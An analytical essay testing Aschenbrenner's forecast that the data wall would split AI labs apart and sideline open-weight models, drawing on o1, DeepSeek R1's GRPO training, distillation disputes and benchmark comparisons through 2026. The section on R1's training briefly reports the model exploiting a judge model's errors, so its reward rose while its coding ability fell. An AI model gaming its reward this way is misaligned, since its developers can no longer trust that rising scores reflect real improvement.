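# Aschenbrenner's claim that the data wall would make AI labs diverge and open models fall behind

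## What Aschenbrenner claimed and how the argument runs

Leopold Aschenbrenner is an investor who worked until spring 2024 on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that American labs were doing very little to keep the methods for building it secret.

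Part of the essay is about what happens when the labs run out of text to train on. Aschenbrenner expected the solutions to be trade secrets that each lab would have to find for itself, so he expected the labs to diverge and open models to have trouble keeping up. He calls these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact, because anyone can download the trained parameters of a model like Meta's Llama 3, while the data and training code usually stay private. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, or not at all. The frontier is the best capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date.

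### The data wall

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. For years developers improved their models by making them bigger and training them on more text. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the usual rule for doing this efficiently, the number of parameters and the number of tokens grow in proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a lab with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the text. A lab can buy more computing power, but the stock of human-written text online grows slowly. The data wall is the point at which training on more internet text stops improving models because the useful text has run out.

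Aschenbrenner estimates the shortage in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an archive of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but a lot of that is spam and duplication, and a fairly simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. He infers that Llama 3 was already using basically all the data, though by those figures it used about half. Under the proportional rule, doubling the data is only enough for a fourfold increase in compute. Aschenbrenner puts the growth in training compute at half an order of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), and at that rate the labs would use up the remaining half in a little over a year.

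Labs can stretch the supply by training on the same text more than once. Each full pass is an epoch, and Aschenbrenner writes that, according to academic work, returns diminish "extremely fast to nil" after 16 epochs. The figure comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to about 9 billion parameters on limited amounts of text. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss (its error in predicting unseen text) only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

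The 16 comes out of a formula they fitted to their runs. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the whole run is worth as much as D′ fresh tokens, where

D′ = U + U·k·(1 − e^(−R/k))

and k is a constant that the fit puts at about 15. Fifteen repeats and the first pass make 16 epochs. Nothing breaks at that point. With the numbers put in, four epochs do the work of about 3.7 epochs' worth of fresh text and sixteen do the work of about 10.5; however long the lab carries on, it never gets past the equivalent of 16. In a figure in the later journal version, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues put the point where repeating becomes worthless at 40 epochs. So Aschenbrenner has the number right, and "extremely fast" is the paper's own wording, but "to nil" belongs a good deal further out, and a reader could easily mistake a fitted constant for a cliff.

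Newer work casts doubt on any single number for how much repetition is useful. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the harm from repeating text depends on how much unique text there is per parameter. When they held the text fixed at a billion tokens and made the model bigger, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. Their fitted curves also predict that, with the text fixed, more compute eventually makes the model worse, whether the lab uses it for a larger model or more repeats, while the 2023 formula predicts only that the gains level off. Aschenbrenner describes labs training ever larger models on a fixed stock of text, so the newer result supports the direction of his argument. It doesn't establish where the wall is for a frontier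 model, which has far more unique text per parameter than a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens.

Repetition could in principle have delayed the data wall by a fair amount. If four passes over 30 trillion tokens are nearly as good as 120 trillion fresh ones, the same arithmetic means the labs would run short of text about three and a half years after Llama 3. That assumes all 30 trillion tokens are worth training on four times, and Aschenbrenner calls the internet "mostly crap". The wall was a reasonable worry in 2024, but its date was very uncertain.

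### From the shortage to the forecast

The argument then runs in five steps.

1. Useful internet text runs out, and training bigger models on more of it stops working.
2. Further progress needs new methods. The candidates are synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from), self-play (a model practising against itself) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for attempts that succeed).
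3. The leading labs no longer publish methods of this kind.
4. Each lab therefore has to find them alone, and some will manage it sooner than others.
5. So the labs diverge, and the developers of open-weight models, who had been working from a shared recipe, lose it.

The methods in step 2 all try to get more learning out of less text. Aschenbrenner compares ordinary training to skimming a dense maths textbook. A student would instead read a couple of pages, talk them over, try the exercises, fail, and try again until the material made sense. His other comparison is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It began by imitating human games and then played millions of games against itself, and he thought the labs needed an equivalent of that second stage for language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the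 essay, that working this out might take between six months and three years. He was fairly confident that somebody would. Part of his evidence was a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that data would probably not be a blocker. That is weak support, because Amodei raises money on the promise of bigger models and would be expected to say so either way. Aschenbrenner allowed "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

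Step 3 describes how the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024. Researchers had earlier published the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), the Chinchilla laws and much else, and Aschenbrenner thought this was why open models were good and why Chinese labs could build decent ones. An unpublished training method that gives a better model for the same computing power is an algorithmic secret. Such secrets raise a lab's effective compute, which is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The step is true of the labs that were leading at the time, but another developer could find a method and publish it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025.

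The inference to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and Patel challenged it directly. He asked why Chinese labs would find it so hard to work out an idea that fits on the back of a napkin. Aschenbrenner answered that the basic approach is quick to communicate but involves many details. He granted that Chinese engineers would learn to run very large training jobs without help. When Patel asked why they could figure that out but not the reinforcement learning, Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and cited the German atomic bomb project. Enrico Fermi had not published his graphite measurements, and the Germans, who had only a mistaken measurement of their own, pursued heavy water instead. Patel replied that the same invention often appears in several places at around the same time, because people can see from the state of a technology what to try next. He doubted that the gap would be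 long. Aschenbrenner still argued that it would be two years, provided the labs secured their secrets.

Patel has the stronger argument here. The German physicists lacked one particular fact and had nobody to check it with. The labs of 2024 knew roughly which methods to try, since Aschenbrenner could name the candidates in a public essay. Only the details were secret, and several well-funded teams may well find those by trial and error.

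Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised two other objections soon after the essay appeared. One reader objected to step 1, arguing that labs had taken the cheap data but plenty of useful data remained for anyone willing to pay for it, and that the most advanced labs would run short of compute before they ran short of data. The reader declined to name any of these untapped sources, so as not to tip off labs that had missed them, which makes the claim hard to assess. If the claim is right, any later gap between labs would come from budgets or something else unrelated to data, and a poorly funded open-weight developer would fall behind even if every method were public. A gap therefore supports Aschenbrenner's argument only to the extent that unequal computing power doesn't explain it.

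The other LessWrong objection is that labs will diverge only if nobody hacks them and their workarounds for the data wall neither leak nor become common practice. Lab security in 2024 gave little reason to assume this. The best evidence comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who describes thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, researchers talking shop at San Francisco parties, and offices where a passer-by can look in through the window. If secrets leak to Beijing that easily, they should also leak between American labs, which should then stay fairly close together.

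### A weaker and a stronger form

Aschenbrenner states the forecast more than once, with varying strength. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, it is explicitly an aside, in one paragraph at the end of the discussion of data. He expects more variance between labs than before. A lab that seems to be at the frontier "could get stuck on the data wall" while another makes a breakthrough and races ahead. He also expects that open source "will have a much harder time competing". He doesn't estimate the size of these effects or date them more precisely than "coming years".

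The chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of *Situational Awareness* calls for much tighter security and relies more heavily on the forecast. Aschenbrenner now expects "far more divergence" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. He writes that a few American labs will be "way ahead", with an advantage worth ten or a hundred times the compute, or more, unless they "instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". A later chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", uses the same multiple to describe an American lead over China.

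Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods add about half an OOM of effective compute a year, so an advantage of one to two OOMs is equivalent to two to four years of research. A lab that is behind also gains roughly half an OOM a year from more computing power, and if it keeps to both trends it reaches the leader's present position in one to two years. The strong form therefore implies a lag of at least a year between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. In places he goes further, as when he told Patel that if China could not steal the new method, "then they're stuck". That implies the lag would keep growing for as long as the method stayed secret.

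The weak form would be wrong only if the leading labs stayed about as close together as they were in 2024, adopting the same kinds of method within months of one another, and open-weight models trailed by no more than they did then. "Harder" leaves some room for argument, because Aschenbrenner could fairly claim to have been partly right if open-weight developers held their position only by spending far more, or if most of them gave up.

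The strong form of the claim is easier to refute. A lag well under a year would contradict it, even if the lag had grown somewhat since 2024. So would a Chinese or open-weight developer getting past the data wall by its own efforts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that grades the essay's predictions, applies a similar standard. It reads the claim as a prediction that open source will fade, marks it wrong, and would reconsider if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two consecutive model generations. The post also considers a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay closed, and accepts that this remains true. But closed models already led in 2024, so the narrow reading predicts almost no change.

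### The leak condition

The word "unless" makes the strong form hard to score, because Aschenbrenner thought a leak was likely. In "Lock Down the Labs" he predicts that the labs will leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. He told Patel that the secrets "probably won't be locked down". In *The Free World Must Prevail* he expects China to steal the key methods and match American capabilities unless the labs change course very soon, and he adds in a footnote that someone could pass on the recipe in a one-hour call. He was already concerned about security before the essay. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) relates his account that OpenAI dismissed him after he shared a security memo with the board.

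Together, these passages cover nearly every outcome. Aschenbrenner forecast that American labs would pull far ahead, but he also forecast leaks, which could explain Chinese open-weight models keeping pace. The claim can be tested only if we require evidence of a leak beyond the fact that a rival caught up.

How a method spreads also matters. Theft, hacking, or an employee who carries the recipe to a competitor would satisfy the condition and excuse the failed forecast. Independent rediscovery would not, because the argument assumes that rivals without the secret stay stuck, and neither would a lab choosing to publish. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to place, because the developer learns from what the product gives its customers rather than by stealing a method. The *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* post counts cheap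 distillation as a sign that the advantage was never secure, and that seems right, since vetting staff and guarding offices would not stop it.

The condition requires the secrets to leak "instantly", so the timing of a leak can also be checked. A leak two years after a breakthrough cannot explain how a rival caught up in six months. A leak is also a weaker explanation if the rival publishes its method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

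## How the way round the data wall was found and spread

Aschenbrenner told Patel that finding a way round the data wall might take between six months and three years. OpenAI demonstrated one about three months later, on 12 September 2024, when it released an early version of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning in a long "chain of thought" before it answers.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and reports that the model kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 got 74% of the answers right in a single attempt, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9%. The announcement doesn't describe the algorithm, the training data or the rewards. OpenAI also hid o1's raw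 chain of thought from users and gave "competitive advantage" as one of several reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers training on o1's reasoning.

Aschenbrenner was right that the lab that found the method would keep it to itself. But anybody could learn from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that it kept working with more compute. That was very useful information for a rival deciding where to spend its budget.

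DeepSeek released R1 about 130 days later, with its weights and a paper on its training. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has appendices on the data, costs and failed experiments.

DeepSeek researchers published the algorithm at the centre of R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. That was four months before *Situational Awareness* and seven months before o1. The o1 announcement doesn't show how closely OpenAI's method resembles GRPO. Still, an algorithm good enough to train R1 was already public when Aschenbrenner predicted that such algorithms would be secret.

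### How R1's training works

Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They first trained it into R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for correct answers.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its working.
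2. A program checks every answer. In maths it compares the final result with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming it runs the code on a set of test cases. The model also earns a reward for keeping its working between the right markers.
3. The program scores each answer against the others for the same question. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its score, called the advantage, is

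   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. An update to the parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. With sixteen answers and only one right, the right answer would get about +3.9, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore needs questions it can sometimes solve. This may be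 partly why DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no real progress on AIME.

PPO, the older algorithm that most labs used for this kind of training, needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computing power. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, including the data for it, at $294,000 in chip rental. That figure excludes the cost of training V3-Base, so it can't be used to estimate what a lab starting from scratch would spend.

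R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, without any worked solutions to imitate. Its answers got longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. But it also mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning and was poor at following instructions. For R1, the team therefore added a few thousand readable examples, then about 800,000 more samples, most of them correct answers from an intermediate version of the model. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness.

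*DeepSeek-R1* compares the finished model with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, and with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
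| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. R1 matches o1 in maths and programming contests but is well behind it in factual recall. On AIME 2025, R1 got 75% and o1 got 80%. Those questions came out after R1 was trained, so its maths results can't be due mainly to having seen the questions before.

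The method eases the shortage of human text because the model writes most of what it learns from. The 26,000 maths questions in R1's training set average 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in all, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train V3-Base. R1-Zero produced around 5.3 million answers to its questions, and the checking program separated the good ones from the bad. This is close to what Aschenbrenner had in mind with his maths student. The method still needs human text. V3-Base had trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues think reinforcement learning brings out abilities that a pretrained model already has.

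The method also needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't reliably tell whether they were correct. For writing and open-ended questions, the team had to use a second model as the judge, and the model in training learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so the team used that kind of reward only in the last 400 steps. Software engineering has checkable answers, but the checks were slow, so R1 got little training there and improved less. A lab that found a good way to reward such work would have a new secret, and Aschenbrenner's argument could apply again.

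### Rediscovery or copying

DeepSeek took a little over four months to follow OpenAI, while the strong form of the forecast implies a year or more. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and published enough about the rest of its method for others to repeat it, so a leak from OpenAI, which would excuse the forecast's error, would explain little.

R1 could also have learned from OpenAI's products. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, though the team denies including them on purpose. Those answers can't account for much of the gain. GPT-4o scored 9% on AIME, so a model that merely imitated it would not reach 78%, and OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. The team also ran a cleaner test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out. Reinforcement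 learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This evidence is DeepSeek's own, but it fits the fact that several other labs produced reasoning models within months of o1.

Patel had expected this kind of rediscovery, and he was right about this breakthrough. DeepSeek then made the method public, a possibility Aschenbrenner leaves out of his argument. Guo and colleagues released the weights, the code for running the model and samples of the training data, but not the full training set.

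### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

R1 was one success, at a moment when a new method had just made large, cheap gains possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, examines whether developers with much less computing power can keep repeating that success. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A poorer lab can try to invent better methods, rebuild the methods of richer labs, or train on the outputs of their models. These approaches close the gap only if they help the poorer lab much more than the richer one.

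Having less compute probably doesn't make a lab better at inventing methods. Scarcity does push researchers towards methods that need less compute, such as GRPO. But finding out which ideas work takes experiments, and labs use most of their compute on those. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The biggest advances, including reasoning models, have mostly come from the labs with the most compute.

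Rebuilding has a better record. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, against a "speculative" 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. On those figures, DeepSeek matched o1 in maths with a tenth of the compute. The o1 figure assumes GPT-4o as the base model and little further training, so the true ratio could be quite different. In an older case from biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information.

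Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that rebuilding other labs' methods makes up for a tenfold disadvantage. Even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving its models. The leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't freed them from paying for research.

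DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1. It also trained one of them, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion parameters active at a time) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
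| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

For a 32-billion-parameter model, copying R1 worked far better than repeating R1's training. It also took little compute, since 800,000 samples of about 5,000 tokens each come to only 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI says the distillation used R1's full probabilities for every possible next token, which a company buying access to a rival's model would not normally get. DeepSeek's paper instead describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, which makes the result more relevant to outsiders because they can buy such text.

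The smaller models do much worse on GPQA, which needs more scientific knowledge. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and a developer still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task. Allowing for these limits, Epoch AI guesses that distillation is equivalent to multiplying a developer's compute several times, but by less than ten.

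It concludes that the three routes together probably can't offset a tenfold gap, although it doesn't rule this out and calls its evidence limited. It also guesses that Chinese developers have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier because the gap in compute has stayed fairly steady. If that is right, open-weight models would trail even if every lab published everything, so their lag is weak evidence about whether labs can keep secrets.

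### The distillation accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced the accounts to the companies using IP addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

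The three cases differ widely in size. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Its requests may have been more useful than their number suggests, because some had Claude grade answers or write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Even so, they are weak evidence that DeepSeek depends on Claude.

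Anthropic goes further and claims that the three labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in making this claim, because it competes with the labs and supports the American export controls on chips, which Chinese progress might otherwise seem to discredit. Anthropic can show from its records that the exchanges took place, but not how much they contributed to the finished models, and it offers no estimate.

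In July the American government took up the charge. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, for its new model, Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026) reported the reply in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, along with complaints from AI experts that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

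The dates make it very unlikely that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. K3 could still have had some late fine-tuning on Fable's answers, since the main training run that turned V3-Base into R1 took about four days. The dates also don't show whether K3 was trained on answers from earlier Claude models.

More accusations followed in September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, named DeepSeek and Moonshot among others, according to Moon (2026) in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for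 the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry mostly defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese material, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Prominent American developers do build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

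If the accusations are broadly true, a lab will struggle to protect its lead by keeping its training method secret, because rivals can copy much of what the method achieved by using the model the lab sells. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, yet the three labs got millions of answers through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Hiding the chain of thought is only a partial defence, because a customer can ask the model to reconstruct it.

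But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and the 32-billion-parameter experiment suggests that a developer without one would have a much harder time. Aschenbrenner's growth rates add up to a tenfold gain in effective compute each year. At that rate, if "several times" means between three and six, losing access to closed models would set a developer back by roughly six to nine months. This would happen once, whereas a developer that was "stuck" would keep falling further behind. Added to the lag that open-weight developers already have, the setback might produce the one-year gap that the strong form requires. The cause would then be lost access to the leaders' models, which could happen if the labs kept their best ones for internal use. A developer could fall behind this way even if it knew how to get round the data wall.

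## Whether the leading labs diverged

Aschenbrenner expected labs to keep their methods secret, to end up with different methods, and to get different results. He treats these as one development, but one can happen without the others. Labs that publish nothing may still find the same technique, and different techniques may produce equally good models. There is good evidence about secrecy and results, but very little about methods.

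### Secrecy

Labs have become more secretive. For the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before, with companies disclosing least about training data and compute. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers revised their criteria for 2025 and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

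Companies also differ a lot in how transparent they are. Stanford (2025) describes three clusters of scores, at around 75, 35 and 15 points, with IBM, which isn't competing for the frontier, at the top. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, meaning how a company builds its model.

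Aschenbrenner was right about secrecy. In July 2026, *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reported on a meeting in San Francisco where researchers from outside the big labs complained that talent, compute and data were collecting inside a few closed labs. The organisers campaign for open research, so the audience was sympathetic to this complaint, but the index also supports it.

### Methods

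The labs' methods look broadly alike from outside. They all moved to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. How much they differ in the details is mostly unknown because the labs stopped publishing them.

How far labs diverge depends partly on the size of each secret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10. Ten multipliers of 1.2 combine to a factor of 6.2. A rival that found only seven of them would be behind by a factor of 1.7, or about three months at Aschenbrenner's growth rates. Labs that each find many small secrets will therefore tend to stay close together, even if each lab finds a different set. A wide gap requires one of the rare large discoveries to stay secret for a long time. Reinforcement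 learning on chains of thought was probably such a discovery, and it was public within about four months.

The same post argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to perhaps a factor of ten in total. If that's right, no lab could have a private advantage of ten to a hundred times from such improvements alone. But the post's author disclaims any expertise, and the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and the data that labs pay human experts to write. Expert data could well give a lab an edge, but other labs can buy such data too, and the companies that recruit the experts often work for several labs at once.

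### Results

The table lists the date by which each of OpenAI's rivals had followed o1 with a reasoning model that has a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some rivals had shown previews earlier. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the ECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

| Developer | Model | Date | Days after o1 | ECI |
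|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 136.6 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 | 141.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 573 | 152.6 |

All the leading labs except Meta followed within six months. The lead has also changed often, at least nominally. GPT-4 was the best model for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of seven weeks.

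That count makes the race look more even than it was, because a lab that overtakes its own model counts as a change at the top. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and it held first place for all but about six weeks of the 21 months between them. Its lead was lasting but narrow. When GPT-5 came out at 150, xAI's best model was at 147 and Google's at 146, a gap of three or four months at the pace the frontier was moving.

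Comparing the best models of four labs at different dates shows how far the group has spread out:

| Lab | Late July 2024 | Mid-April 2026, as scored that spring | Mid-April 2026, as rescored by September | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 128.8 | 157.7 | 158.6 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 156.2 | 155.9 | 162.5 |
| Google | 127.2 | 156.6 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 155.1 | 152.6 | 155.2 |
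| Highest minus lowest | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

On the scores Epoch AI published in spring 2026, the four labs were as close together as when Aschenbrenner wrote. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, and the same April models now look more than twice as far apart. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so I would not put much weight on either estimate of the April gap. The April comparison also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview because it has no score in these tables. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's entry for that month, as a step on the way to Mythos Preview.

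The August gap between Anthropic and Meta is too large to be noise. But progress at the frontier has also sped up, from 6 points a year before reasoning models to 14 since. At those rates, the 2.8-point gap in 2024 and the 7.3-point gap in 2026 both equal about six months of progress. The wider gap in ability gives the weak form of the forecast some support, but less than the raw scores suggest, because the lag in time is about the same.

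Every lab in the table has released new models since August. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company with its own index, ranked Meta third among labs in September, ahead of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on that index in October, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

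The gaps are wider on some professional work. On the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of attempts, the best Meta model 6%, the best OpenAI model 4.8% and the best Google model 3.2%. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme, so a modest difference in quality can produce a threefold difference in pass rate. Still, a general index can hide real specialisation, and Anthropic models take the top three places here.

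### Meta's fall and recovery

Aschenbrenner warned that a lab near the frontier might get stuck while others raced ahead, and Meta comes closest to fitting that description. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the ECI, about a month after Claude 3.5 Sonnet first passed that score. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.0, a score o1-mini had passed nearly seven months earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released the week before Maverick, scored 144.6. Epoch AI's table lists no new Meta model for the next year.

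A rival's secret is a poor explanation for this, because DeepSeek had published R1's method 75 days before Llama 4 came out. That may have been too late for Meta to use it in Llama 4, but the timing can't explain the year that followed. Alibaba released Qwen3, which scored 139.6, only three weeks after Llama 4.

Lack of compute doesn't explain it either. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, took 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about the same as the May 2025 version of R1, but Scout scored 130.5 and R1 scored 142.0.

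The remaining explanation is management, meaning what Meta chose to work on and how well it did the work. The case for it rests mostly on ruling out the other explanations, but the timing also fits. Meta reorganised its AI research in mid-2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, and released Muse Spark as the new lab's first model the following April. The hiring makes it harder to test Aschenbrenner's forecast, because if the recruits brought unpublished methods with them, Meta recovered through the kind of leak he allowed for. I know of no public evidence on whether they did.

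How far Meta has recovered depends on the measure. Muse Spark arrived two months after the first model to reach its level on the spring scores, but nearly five months after on the rescored ones. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, and Hashim, in *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, thought it might not match the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Muse Spark 1.2 was still six months behind on the ECI in August. By October, Meta claimed to have closed the gap, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, and the Artificial Analysis scores largely support that claim. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the new models the next step on its "scaling ladder", which suggests that the improvement came partly from more compute.

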